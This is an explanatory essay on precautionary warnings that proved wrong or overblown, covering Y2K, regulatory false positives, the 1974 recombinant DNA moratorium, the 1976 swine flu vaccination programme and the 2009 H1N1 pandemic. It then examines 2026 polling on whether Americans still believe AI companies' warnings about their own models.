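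Quiggin, an economist who had publicly doubted the danger in 1999, concluded that most of the money spent on Y2K had been wasted. The main evidence is that people who had prepared very little came through without serious problems. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and Italians repaired only critical systems. In November a British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around New Year. Neither country had serious problems, nor did the many small businesses, in Australia and elsewhere, that had done nothing.

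Defenders of the Y2K spending replied that late starters had benefited from other people's repairs. Motorola's $225 million budget, for example, included help for its Asian suppliers and overtime for staff who supported paging and radio networks in Italy. Quiggin found this hard to reconcile with the official view that people had to check vast numbers of individual devices, and asked why Australia had not copied Italy if Italy's approach worked. This last point is weaker than it sounds, because not every country can wait for another to do the repairs.

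The reply weakens the sceptics' evidence but does not cancel it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a reader begins with even odds that the bug was serious, and that a poorly prepared country would be undisturbed 95% of the time if the bug was minor but only 20% of the time if it was serious. Italy's quiet New Year then cuts the chance that the bug was serious from 50% to about 17%. If shared repairs mean that even a serious bug would have left Italy undisturbed 60% of the time, the chance falls only to about 39%.

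Sceptics also had evidence before the date arrived. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, and the consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur in 1999. Nobody reported a critical failure that year. Quiggin thought this should have persuaded governments to repair the most important systems in advance and fix the rest if they broke.

The cost-loss rule supports that approach. If checking an office's clock-in machines costs $500 and fixing a failure afterwards costs $600, checking is worthwhile only when a failure is more than 83% likely. If a $5 million repair protects an air traffic system from a $500 million disaster, a risk of just over 1% is enough to justify the repair. So people could be right to warn about Y2K and still spend far too much on it.

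Few officials had a reason to argue for spending less. Quiggin points out that they would be blamed if a disaster followed, but if they recommended full repairs, they could credit the repairs for a quiet New Year. Fear of lawsuits added to this pressure in English-speaking countries. Looking back in the blog post *Y2K*, Quiggin wrote that sceptics had received "vindication, but no credit".

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

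Critics of the precautionary principle say that it leads governments to regulate many risks that turn out to be minor or imaginary. The principle has many versions, but most put the burden of proof on people who oppose protection against a possible threat. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, part of a 2013 European Environment Agency report, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 health and environmental cases that critics had called false alarms and agreed that four were.

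To count as a "regulatory false positive", a case had to pass two tests. Regulators must have acted against a suspected risk, and later evidence must have shown, with at least "high confidence" (67% or more), that the risk was not real. Hansen and Tickner relied first on reviews by international bodies, then on national ones, and then on journal articles. Their list of cases breaks down as follows:

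| Category | Cases | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Evidence indicated a real danger. | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | The evidence was uncertain or disputed. | Mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | People raised an alarm, but regulators did not act. | The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Critics had considered only some of the possible harms. | Nuclear power |
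| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Reducing one risk could increase another. | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | The case passed both tests. | Saccharin |

Besides saccharin, the false positives were the 1976 swine flu vaccination programme, American regulators' reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. Hansen and Tickner did not think all four were bad decisions. Saccharin had caused bladder cancer in rats, and when regulators required a warning label in 1977, they could not have known that the mechanism would turn out not to apply to people.

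The low total depends heavily on the sorting rules. The MMR scare was a false alarm in the ordinary sense, and it led some British parents not to vaccinate their children, but it doesn't count here because no regulator restricted the vaccine. If the suspected hazards proved harmless in all the undecided cases and all the alarms that didn't lead to regulation, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 47. The real number is probably in between.

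Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised an earlier article on the same 88 cases, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Cox argued that its criteria could classify non-existent risks as real. For example, regulators often assume the worst when they set limits, and Hansen and colleagues had treated some of these assumptions as facts. If Cox is right, some of the 28 "real" risks were misclassified.

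In an article published by Cambridge Network, the Scientific Alliance objected that "high confidence" was the reviewers' subjective judgement, and that they had no good reason to leave genetically modified crops undecided. Hansen and Tickner acknowledged that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and published the full list so that they could do so.

The review also does not give a false alarm ratio for precautions in general, because its cases came from critics' lists rather than from a sample of all regulations. It is good evidence that critics often call a warning false before anyone knows whether it is, but weaker evidence for Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that fear of false positives is "misplaced".

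Other critics object to the precautionary principle itself. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that societies become safer largely through trial and error, so blocking new technologies to avoid possible harm can leave people worse off. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that a strict version of the principle gives no guidance, because precautions carry risks too. A writer for the Hoover Institution cites Peru, where officials short of money used a possible cancer risk to justify ending the chlorination of much of the country's water. Hansen and Tickner list the cholera outbreak there as undecided.

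In terms of the cost-loss rule, these critics argue that C is larger than it looks. If a precaution with an apparent C of 1 also deprives people of benefits worth 2, C becomes 3, the threshold rises from 5% to 15%, and a warning about a 10% risk is no longer justified. Hansen and Tickner reply that precaution can stimulate research and innovation, which would lower C. Regulators can sometimes lower it too, by choosing a milder measure. Nitrites, for example, prevent botulism but can form carcinogens. Instead of banning them, American officials made bacon producers use less nitrite and add a chemical that blocks the carcinogens from forming.

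### What would count against the warning?

John Koskinen, who led the American government's work on Y2K, said in January 2000 that without the previous two years' repairs, the world as we knew it would have ended. That may have been true of some systems, but he could have said the same if the bug had been harmless. Anyone whose warning has not come true can claim to have prevented the harm, so the claim is weak evidence that the warning was right unless they said beforehand what would show it was wrong.

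When a lab announces that it is withholding a model, it could state how much damage it expects within a year of similar models becoming public. If that damage did not appear, the lab would have to admit an error or explain why its prediction was a bad test of the warning.

People also need to collect the evidence while they still can. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion on Y2K, and the government's only published review was a 17-page report that did not compare costs with benefits. Several kinds of evidence can help to separate prevention from error:

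- **Places that took no precaution.** If they suffer no more than the others, the warning was probably exaggerated, unless they were protected by other people's work, as Italy may have been.
- **Tests without the protection.** *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* described the bug as an error that people could test and correct. An engineer could set the clock forward on an unrepaired copy of a system and see what broke. Testers can likewise try a withheld model without its safeguards on an isolated network.
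- **Records of what the precaution caught.** These should include how bad each fault would have been. Before 2000, over 70% of companies in American surveys had already had Y2K glitches, but the public had noticed almost none of them. Faults were common, then, and usually mild.
- **Early results.** A warner who expects a third of the failures in the first year should become less worried if that year is quiet.
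- **Differences in effort.** If the precaution works, places that did more should suffer less, after allowing for how exposed they were to begin with.
- **What happens when the precaution ends.** OpenAI eventually published the full GPT-2, for example. If little harm follows a release, the danger had either passed or was never large, and the warner should have to show what changed during the delay.

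## What happened to trust after precautions in biology and public health?

Scientists and health officials have several times taken costly precautions against a harm that did not occur or was milder than they had feared. Three cases are documented well enough to compare: the pause in recombinant DNA research in 1974, the American swine flu vaccinations of 1976 and the response to the H1N1 flu pandemic of 2009. Suspicion about motives seems to have damaged trust at least as much as the errors did, although good public surveys exist only for the 2009 case.

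### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In the early 1970s biologists learned to put such DNA into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into bacteria. The usual laboratory bacterium, E. coli, also lives in the human gut and can swap genes with bacteria that cause disease.

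The letter's eleven signatories acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause might prevent some worthwhile experiments. Two of them, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had helped invent the technique, so they were asking for limits on their own work. They later had something to gain from it, since Stanford University applied for a patent on their method in November 1974 and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. But the letter was hardly needed to advertise the technique, because other biologists were already planning to use it.

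Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium. In February 1975 about 150 scientists and a few lawyers and journalists met at Asilomar, in California, to decide what should follow. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued similar guidelines. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not easily survive outside the laboratory, and a few experiments remained off limits. The agency relaxed the rules considerably from 1979 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s.

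Nobody has traced any public health harm to this research. The precautions might explain why the first few years were safe, but they can't easily explain the safety of the decades since, when far more laboratories have worked under much looser rules. So the particular dangers in the letter were probably small, though the letter described them only as possible.

The warning brought biologists more attention than some of them wanted. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held up some experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months, and Congress considered bills to regulate the field. Paul Berg had led the group behind the letter. In a March 1977 interview recounted in Distillations magazine, he said of the decision, "In that time and place it was the right thing to do," but he did not know what he would answer if he had to do it again. James Watson, who had also signed the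 letter, came to see the alarm as a mistake and campaigned against the restrictions.

Berg later took a more favourable view, arguing that scientists had won the public's trust because the people who raised the alarm had the most reason to want to be left alone. Psychologists found the same effect when speakers argued against their own interests. This plausibly explains why Congress passed none of the bills, but Berg was judging his own decision, and nobody seems to have surveyed the public's trust in biologists' warnings before and after the moratorium.

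By the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar conference in 2025, people were arguing less about whether the 1974 alarm had been justified than about who should have taken part in the conference. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, described Asilomar's reputation as "near-mythic" and saw its legacy as the idea that scientists can govern themselves, rather than any particular rule. The anniversary meeting drew about 300 people, and the organisers had tried to make the group more diverse. Some of those at the meeting held a "burial ceremony" on the beach for the original conference, according to a news report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society.

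The microbiologist Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public (2025) that so few people did genetic engineering in 1975 that they could keep it more or less under control. The tools are now cheap and widespread, and Imperiale no longer thinks researchers alone should decide how the science proceeds. Others still consider the 1975 Asilomar meeting a success. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, wrote that anyone who uses insulin should be grateful for both genetic engineering and Asilomar, since genetically engineered microbes now make the drug.

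### Swine flu in 1976

In January 1976 a flu outbreak began among army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. Most of those tested had an ordinary strain, but 13 had swine flu, and one of them died after leaving his sickbed for an overnight hike. Blood tests suggested that swine flu had infected several hundred others. Experts associated the virus with the 1918 pandemic, which had killed about 500,000 Americans, and almost nobody under 50 had any immunity to the virus. But doctors looked for other outbreaks and found none anywhere in the world.

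*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reconstructs what happened next from interviews and official files. On 10 March a committee of experts met at the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency that tracks infectious disease. Most members later recalled that they had privately put the chance of an epidemic at between 2% and 20%, but they did not discuss these figures. One member, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence would make them stockpile the vaccine instead of giving it to everyone, but nobody answered.

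The risk sounded greater each time someone passed it on. The CDC's director, David Sencer, warned in a memo of "a strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. He offered the government four options, three of which he had written to be rejected, and gave it two weeks to decide. David Mathews, the cabinet secretary responsible for health, then told the budget director that projections showed the virus killing a million Americans that year. That would have required the virus both to spread and to be as deadly as in 1918. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that if each had a 2% chance, the combined odds were exceedingly long, at 1 in 2,500.

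On 24 March President Gerald Ford, flanked by the rival polio vaccine pioneers Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, announced a plan to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child" in the country. It was an election year, and some journalists suspected a political stunt. CDC staff had told CBS privately that the evidence did not justify the programme. Neustadt and Fineberg concluded that party politics played no part in the decision, and that Ford wanted to protect the public. They blamed overconfident experts and personal agendas. For example, several of the doctors hoped to show the country the value of preventive medicine.

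No outbreak followed, but the plan stayed in place. When Ford asked in July whether anything had changed, officials told him that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. Most specialists by then thought it less likely, but officials had no estimate to lower. Vaccination started on 1 October, after a long dispute over who would pay if people sued. Ten days later, three elderly people with heart conditions died soon after receiving the vaccine at one clinic in Pittsburgh, and nine states briefly suspended vaccination. The CDC explained only then that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people aged 70 to 74 die on any given day. Planners had expected such coincidences but hadn't warned the public, partly because they feared discouraging people from getting vaccinated.

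The vaccine had a rare but serious side effect. By December doctors had noticed more cases than expected of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis and occasionally death. The government stopped the programme on 16 December, after vaccinating more than 40 million people. Early estimates put the risk of the disorder at about 1 in 105,000 and the risk of death at 1 in 2 million, which implies roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths.

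Even these risks would have been worth taking if an epidemic had been likely enough. Vaccinating all 213 million Americans would have killed about 107 people. If an epidemic would have killed 50,000 and the vaccine would have saved them all, vaccination would on average have saved more lives than it took at any probability of an epidemic above about 0.2%. The committee's estimates in March were at least ten times that. After nine months without an outbreak, the probability may well have been below 0.2%. The original warning is therefore easier to defend than the failure to reconsider it. Neustadt and Fineberg thought the government should have made the vaccine at once but waited for an agreed trigger, such as a second outbreak, before using it.

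Those who ran the programme still defended it decades later. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) argue that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to underreact, but accept that the president's public role was a mistake. They also say the CDC deliberately played down the comparison with 1918, although the 1918 death toll was the second fact listed in Sencer's own memo. In *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, Kilbourne (2006) likewise defends his "unyielding position" in favour of immediate vaccination. He had predicted a pandemic in the New York Times, advised the government on its response and developed the virus strain used in the vaccine.

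The programme damaged the CDC's standing among people who followed health policy closely. A television science reporter told Neustadt and Fineberg that the CDC had been almost the last federal agency that journalists widely trusted, and had now "lost its innocence". When the government proposed a much smaller flu programme in 1978, some members of a Senate subcommittee scoffed that it came from "the same folks who brought us swine flu". Neustadt and Fineberg suspected the effect on the wider public was small, but said nobody had good information about it.

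Some trust seems to have returned quickly. In February 1977 the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, had to decide whether to release vaccine for elderly and sick people during an outbreak of a different flu strain. The only available doses also contained the swine flu vaccine. He asked a broader group of experts to debate the question in front of reporters and television cameras, then followed their advice to release the doses. The Washington Post praised the decision and the "wide-open way" he had made it. Califano had dismissed Sencer and later commissioned Neustadt and Fineberg's study, so he had reasons to want a contrast with the previous administration. He wrote in the study's introduction that he had not tried to influence it.

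### The 2009 pandemic

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an H1N1 flu pandemic on 11 June 2009. Governments ordered millions of doses of vaccine, many of which arrived after the main waves had peaked. Laboratories had confirmed about 18,000 deaths worldwide by May 2010, but such counts miss most flu deaths, and the CDC later estimated the true number at roughly 150,000 to 575,000. The pandemic warning was correct, but the disease was much milder than officials had feared.

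A year after the declaration, *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"* (Cohen and Carter, 2010) revealed that key scientists who advised the WHO on pandemic planning had done paid work for drug companies that stood to gain from the advice. The WHO had never disclosed this. An accompanying editorial, *Conflicts of interest and pandemic flu* (Godlee, 2010), gave the example of an expert who wrote the WHO's guidance on antiviral drugs while receiving payments from Roche, the maker of Tamiflu. The WHO was also keeping secret who sat on the emergency committee that advised it on the pandemic. That same week, a committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly approved a report that complained of wasted public money, according to CIDRAP's *BMJ, European group criticize WHO pandemic actions*.

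The payments were real, but they don't show that the advice would otherwise have been different. Medical Xpress (2010) noted that Cohen and Carter had no direct evidence of influence. *WHO's Chan Responds To Allegations Of Misconduct On Flu Pandemic* (Mara, 2010) reported that the WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, insisted commercial interests had not entered her decision-making "for one second". Two Canadian doctors, whose article Inside Story describes, thought instead that the WHO had stuck too rigidly to existing plans after dropping the requirement that a pandemic cause widespread severe disease.

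The WHO asked 29 outside experts to review its response. Their chair, Harvey Fineberg, had studied the 1976 programme. The panel reported in 2011 that it had found no evidence of wrongdoing, but it criticised the WHO for concealing the emergency committee's membership and for its weak procedures on conflicts of interest. According to Godlee, most of the advisers had openly declared their industry ties elsewhere, so the WHO could have published them with little downside.

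Surveys recorded a fall in trust, but some of it came too early for the conflicts of interest to explain. van der Weerd, Timmermans and colleagues (2011), in *Monitoring the level of government trust, risk perception and intention*, analysed 16 telephone surveys of 8,060 people in the Netherlands:

| 2009 | April–May | June–August | August–November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the government (0 to 15) | 9.29 | 8.61 | 8.52 |
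| How vulnerable people felt (0 to 5) | 1.59 | 2.31 | 2.42 |
| People who intended to protect themselves | 27.6% | 45.0% | 54.2% |

Most of the fall in trust had happened by the summer, before anyone knew how the pandemic would turn out and long before Cohen and Carter's article. Yet by the end, twice as many people intended to take precautions. People can trust the government a little less and still act on its warnings if they think the danger is getting closer.

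*Longitudinal Investigation of Public Trust in Institutions* (Bangerter, Krings and colleagues, 2012) followed 602 people in French-speaking Switzerland from spring 2009 to spring 2010. Trust fell for seven of the eight institutions in the survey, and most for the WHO, the drug industry and medical organisations. Bangerter and colleagues suggest that allegations of links between the WHO and the industry, which the media covered in early 2010, may explain why trust in both fell so much. That is a reasonable guess, but trust in these institutions also started fairly high and had further to fall.

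The second Swiss survey asked half of the participants how much they trusted the institutions to handle swine flu and the other half how much they trusted them to handle bird flu. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly. The loss of trust therefore seems to have extended to a disease that was not part of the controversy, as one would expect if people had changed their minds about the institutions rather than about one warning. Of those asked, 44% believed that the Swiss government had exaggerated the crisis to use up its stocks of Tamiflu.

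Early in the pandemic, over two-thirds of people in Britain already thought the media were exaggerating, according to *Who is sceptical about emerging public health threats?* These people were less likely to follow advice such as washing their hands more often. Han and colleagues found in *Predictors of influenza vaccine uptake* that many people who turned down the vaccine thought it was unsafe, that healthy people did not need it, or that there had been too much fuss.

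The best evidence about later behaviour comes from France. *Trends in seasonal influenza vaccine coverage of target groups in France* reports that vaccination against seasonal flu rose by 5% to 9% in five of eight at-risk groups during the pandemic, then fell in most groups the following winter. The controversy over mass vaccination may explain part of the fall, but some decline was likely once officials ended their pandemic campaign urging people to get both the seasonal and pandemic vaccines.

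### Error, harm or hidden interests?

| | Recombinant DNA | Swine flu, 1976 | H1N1, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Size of the error** | No known harm to public health | No epidemic | A real pandemic, but milder than feared |
| **Harm from the precaution** | Delayed research | Hundreds of cases of paralysis and some deaths | Wasted vaccine and a rare side effect |
| **Suspicions about motives** | Few, since the scientists restricted their own work | Election-year politics | Undisclosed payments from drug companies |
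| **Effect on trust** | Not measured | Clear damage among journalists and politicians, unknown among the public | Moderate falls in surveys |

The size of the error seems to explain the least about what happened to trust. The biologists of 1974 were at least as wrong as the WHO in 2009, yet people still invoke their warning as a model for new technologies, including AI, as Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* describes. But nobody surveyed the public about the biologists, so a fall in trust could have gone unnoticed.

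Harm from the precaution clearly mattered in 1976, when it ended the programme, but it can't account for the survey results from 2009 and early 2010 in the same way. One of the H1N1 vaccines, Pandemrix, did increase the risk of narcolepsy, mainly in children and teenagers, but doctors did not warn about this until August 2010. Fear of harm may have been enough to explain the results, since 72% of the Swiss participants already thought the vaccine could have unknown or problematic side effects.

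Hidden interests don't fully explain the loss of trust either, because Dutch trust fell before the charges appeared. But suspicion about motives was present in both flu cases and largely absent from the recombinant DNA case, and in 1976 it did damage even though it was mostly wrong. *Canadian national surveys on pandemic influenza preparations* found that 73.4% of respondents said special privileges for the wealthy would reduce their trust in the authorities "a great deal", while 55.7% said the same of inaccurate information. This is some indirect evidence that many people forgive mistakes more easily than signs that officials are serving someone else, though people are poor at predicting their own reactions and the question concerned unfairness rather than secret payments.

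### What an AI company has in common with them

Like the biologists of 1974, an AI company that warns about its own model helped to create the danger and understands it better than most outsiders. But the biologists asked everyone to stop, including themselves, and everyone did. When one lab withholds a model, its competitors carry on. The biologists also had no products to sell yet, whereas an AI company may profit from its warning.

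The financial interest of AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI is public, so the scandal of 2009 has no exact equivalent in their own warnings. The comparison fits better with the outside experts who support them. If an academic or safety evaluator endorses a lab's warning and later turns out to have held its shares or received its money, the public may lose trust in both the expert and the lab. The lab can avoid this by publishing such ties when it issues the warning.

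AI companies share the health officials' difficulty with probabilities. Officials in 1976 described the risk as "possible, but unknown", and the programme kept going because no new evidence could count against that description. A lab that describes a model's dangers the same way will have the same trouble deciding when to release it. Alexander's unanswered question is also worth asking about a restricted release: what evidence would make the company change course, and to what?

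A vaccination programme needs millions of people to cooperate and can injure identifiable people who were healthy beforehand, whereas an AI lab can withhold a model without anyone's cooperation. The people who lose by not having the model, such as a programmer who could have fixed a security flaw sooner with it, may never know. A lab's mistaken precaution may therefore provoke less anger than the swine flu vaccine did, and the lab would be under less pressure to find out whether the precaution did more good than harm.

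Califano and the WHO both asked outsiders to examine what had gone wrong and published the results. Neustadt and Fineberg could compare Sencer's memories with his memo because the government opened its files to them. An AI company could give independent reviewers the same access to its internal risk estimates, but it can refuse unless the law requires access.

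## Does the public still believe warnings about AI?

Most Americans think AI could be dangerous, and most don't trust the people who run AI companies. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none.

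Since 73% and 74% add up to 147%, at least 47% of those polled were both worried about AI and distrustful of the companies' leaders. If the two attitudes were unrelated, the overlap would be about 54%. A much larger overlap would suggest that fear and distrust go together, but we can't work out its size from the two totals alone.

People who distrust these leaders may doubt their competence or their willingness to put safety before money, rather than their honesty. Someone who accepted Jacob Coxon's accusations against the labs would believe in the danger and trust the labs less because of it.

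### Do people think the warnings are sincere?

Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, days after Coxon's resignation. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about half thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed their own warnings. Another 26% thought the warnings were marketing, meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, called the sceptics "a loud minority".

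That is about two to one in favour of sincerity, but only 24% of people in Quinnipiac's poll had some or a lot of trust in AI leaders. If the two polls reflect the same public, roughly a quarter of Americans think the leaders are sincere but don't trust them.

Another figure seems to show that few people think the dangers are exaggerated, but it comes from a question about something else. Wiblin, a podcast host who interviewed Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center, published a summary stating that only 21% of the public thought media coverage exaggerated AI. The original is in Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025), *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, a survey of 5,023 adults from 9 to 15 June 2025. Pew asked people to think about everything they had heard or read about AI:

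| AI has been… | Share |
|---|---|
| made a bigger deal than it really is | 21% |
| made a smaller deal than it really is | 36% |
| described about right | 36% |

(Another 5% had heard nothing about AI.)

The question mentioned neither the media nor danger. A person who thought companies oversold AI's benefits and played down its risks could reasonably have chosen any of the three answers. The survey also took place more than a year before the warnings of September 2026.

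Nobody seems to have asked a national sample whether AI companies exaggerate the dangers of their own models, or whether earlier warnings that came to nothing have made people doubt new ones. So polls can't directly show whether false alarms have made the public less likely to believe AI companies.

### How the question changes the answer

Concern about extinction appears to have risen steeply during 2026, but the pollsters asked different questions. The March figure comes from YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*.

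| Poll in 2026 | What people considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, March | Whether a technology will cause the end of the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
| Politico, 13–15 September | Whether advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% saw at least a moderate risk |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, published 30 September | Whether future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

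YouGov asked what a technology "will" do and did not name AI, while Quinnipiac asked what AI "could potentially" do. More people will agree with the weaker statement even if opinion has not changed between the polls. The 63% in Politico's poll combines 17% who thought it "almost certain" that AI could destroy humanity, 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one.

Poll results also depend on the answers offered. In Politico's poll, 48% thought AI was already good enough and that developers should pause, while 31% preferred to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, also found that Americans preferred slower development to a complete stop, and that most worried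 about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

### Has concern grown?

Only surveys that repeat the same question can show whether the public still believes warnings about AI, and Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run figures on AI are rare. The figures below come from three organisations that have asked the same question over several years: Pew (its surveys), Gallup (2026) and YouGov (*Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*).

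| Americans who… | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew, all adults) | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | A majority |
| think AI does more harm than good (Gallup, ages 18 to 29) | – | 30% | 27% | 36% | 47% |
| are concerned about AI ending humanity (YouGov, liberals) | – | 42% | – | – | 61% |
| are concerned about AI ending humanity (YouGov, conservatives) | – | 45% | – | – | 44% |

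Pew's measure of public concern about AI jumped between 2022 and 2023. In that period, ChatGPT became popular and prominent researchers signed the open letter calling for a pause in AI training, so the effects of the product and the warnings are hard to separate. Concern then stayed level for two years while company leaders kept issuing warnings.

Pew Research Center ran its latest survey from 22 to 28 June 2026 (*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026). The majority in the table, reported in TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life*, therefore predates both the July break-in at Hugging Face and the September warnings.

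The YouGov figures suggest that politics now affects how people respond to warnings. Liberals and conservatives were about equally worried in 2023 and have had access to the same warnings since. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a similar divide in a poll from 18 to 21 September, in which 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. Conservatives may be following Donald Trump, who has played down the danger. But the gap is smaller in other polls. In Politico's, 60% of people who voted for Trump in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters.

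The September warnings seem not to have changed public opinion about the pace of AI, if polls taken before and after them are a fair measure. Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* reported that 63% of Americans told Pew in June that AI was advancing too quickly. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported that 64% told the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in October that it was developing too fast.

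However, about 16% of Pew's sample chose none of the three speeds, compared with about 1% in the AP-NORC poll. Among people who chose one, the share who thought AI was moving too fast fell from 75% to 65%. Few people are likely to have become calmer about AI that autumn, so the fall probably comes from differences between the polls. For the same reason, the unchanged 64% is not reliable evidence that the warnings had no effect.

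### What a single warning can do

Experiments can separate the effect of a warning from the effect of other news. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* tested the effects of both how writers describe AI and what they say about it. Between January and May 2026, 815 Americans answered questions about AI before and after reading one of five sets of articles.

Four of the sets explained either language models or the systems that recommend products and videos, in human-like or plainer terms. The researchers compared the two styles on 13 measures, including fear of losing control of AI and confidence in safety testing. The evidence favoured little or no difference on 12 of them and was unclear on the other, the belief that AI will be as good as human teachers. Writing that a model "thinks" therefore seems to have little immediate effect, though the researchers did not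 rule out an effect from reading such language for years.

The fifth set, called "Doomsday", consisted of three published articles about catastrophic risks from AI. One passage suggested that AI might soon rival nuclear weapons in power. The 97 people who read this set became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing could make AI safe.

Bayes factors compare how well the results fit a real change and no change. The factor was about 37 for safety testing and over 147,000 for AI's effect on society, both very strong evidence of a change. People's fear of losing control of AI, which is closest to what the labs' leaders warn about, did not clearly change. The analysis had no comparison group, and the questions about safety testing were different before and after the reading, so some of the change on that topic may come from the questions.

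Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 attendees at an event at Harvard. The attendees' median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimates and nobody raised them. The audience had chosen to come and was already unusually worried, and Soares works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns on this risk.

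Both studies suggest that a warning can change people's minds within an hour or two, at least if they are new to the subject. Neither study tested a warning from a company that people distrust, or measured how long the change lasted. In Hovland and Weiss's 1951 experiment, about half of a trusted source's effect had disappeared after four weeks.

### Why are people worried?

People may be accepting the companies' warnings even though they distrust the companies. The experiments, like Hoes and Gilardi's tests with headlines, show that warnings can change people's minds, but they don't show that warnings from distrusted companies do. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) gives this explanation some indirect support. It found that 40% of Americans thought generative AI was very or extremely risky for society, but only 23% thought it was that risky for themselves.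 People who see more risk to society than to themselves have probably learned about much of it from the news rather than from experience.

Landymore goes further and concludes that the public is "buying what AI leaders are saying". But people can agree with AI leaders without having learned anything from them. Yam told Wiblin that a notable share of people in Pew's 2025 survey mentioned the films *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* when explaining their views in their own words. Ron Theusch, a truck driver interviewed about the AP-NORC poll, also mentioned *Terminator*, which came out decades before Anthropic or OpenAI existed.

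Alternatively, people may fear AI because they distrust its makers. That distrust is older than the warnings of 2026. Public Citizen, which campaigns for regulation, lists a poll from August 2023 in which 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that people who feared uncontrollable AI were more likely to think regulation was insufficient. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

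None of this shows that distrust comes first. A warning could itself make people trust a company less, just as messages about health risks reduced trust in chatbots by 0.45 standard deviations among the 500 people in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*. An earlier YouGov poll also found the opposite of what we would expect if distrust of AI's makers were the main cause of fear. Among people who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63% were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them.

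The remaining possibility is that jobs, everyday experience and accidents worry people whatever the companies say. This best explains the general dislike of AI, much of which came before the best-known events of 2026:

- The Washington Times (2026) reported an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters from 27 February to 3 March, in which 57% thought AI's costs outweighed its benefits and 34% thought the opposite. Anthropic did not announce Claude Mythos until April.
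- Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) described a backlash in May over jobs, electricity prices, inequality and the environment. Students had booed a graduation speaker who called AI the next industrial revolution.
- In Pew's 2025 survey, 57% of people rated AI's risks to society as high. When Pew asked them why, 27% mentioned the loss of human skills and connections, and only 17% mentioned the difficulty of controlling AI.

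People may also respond more to dangers they can see. The Argument reported that voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, where workers were already most exposed to AI.

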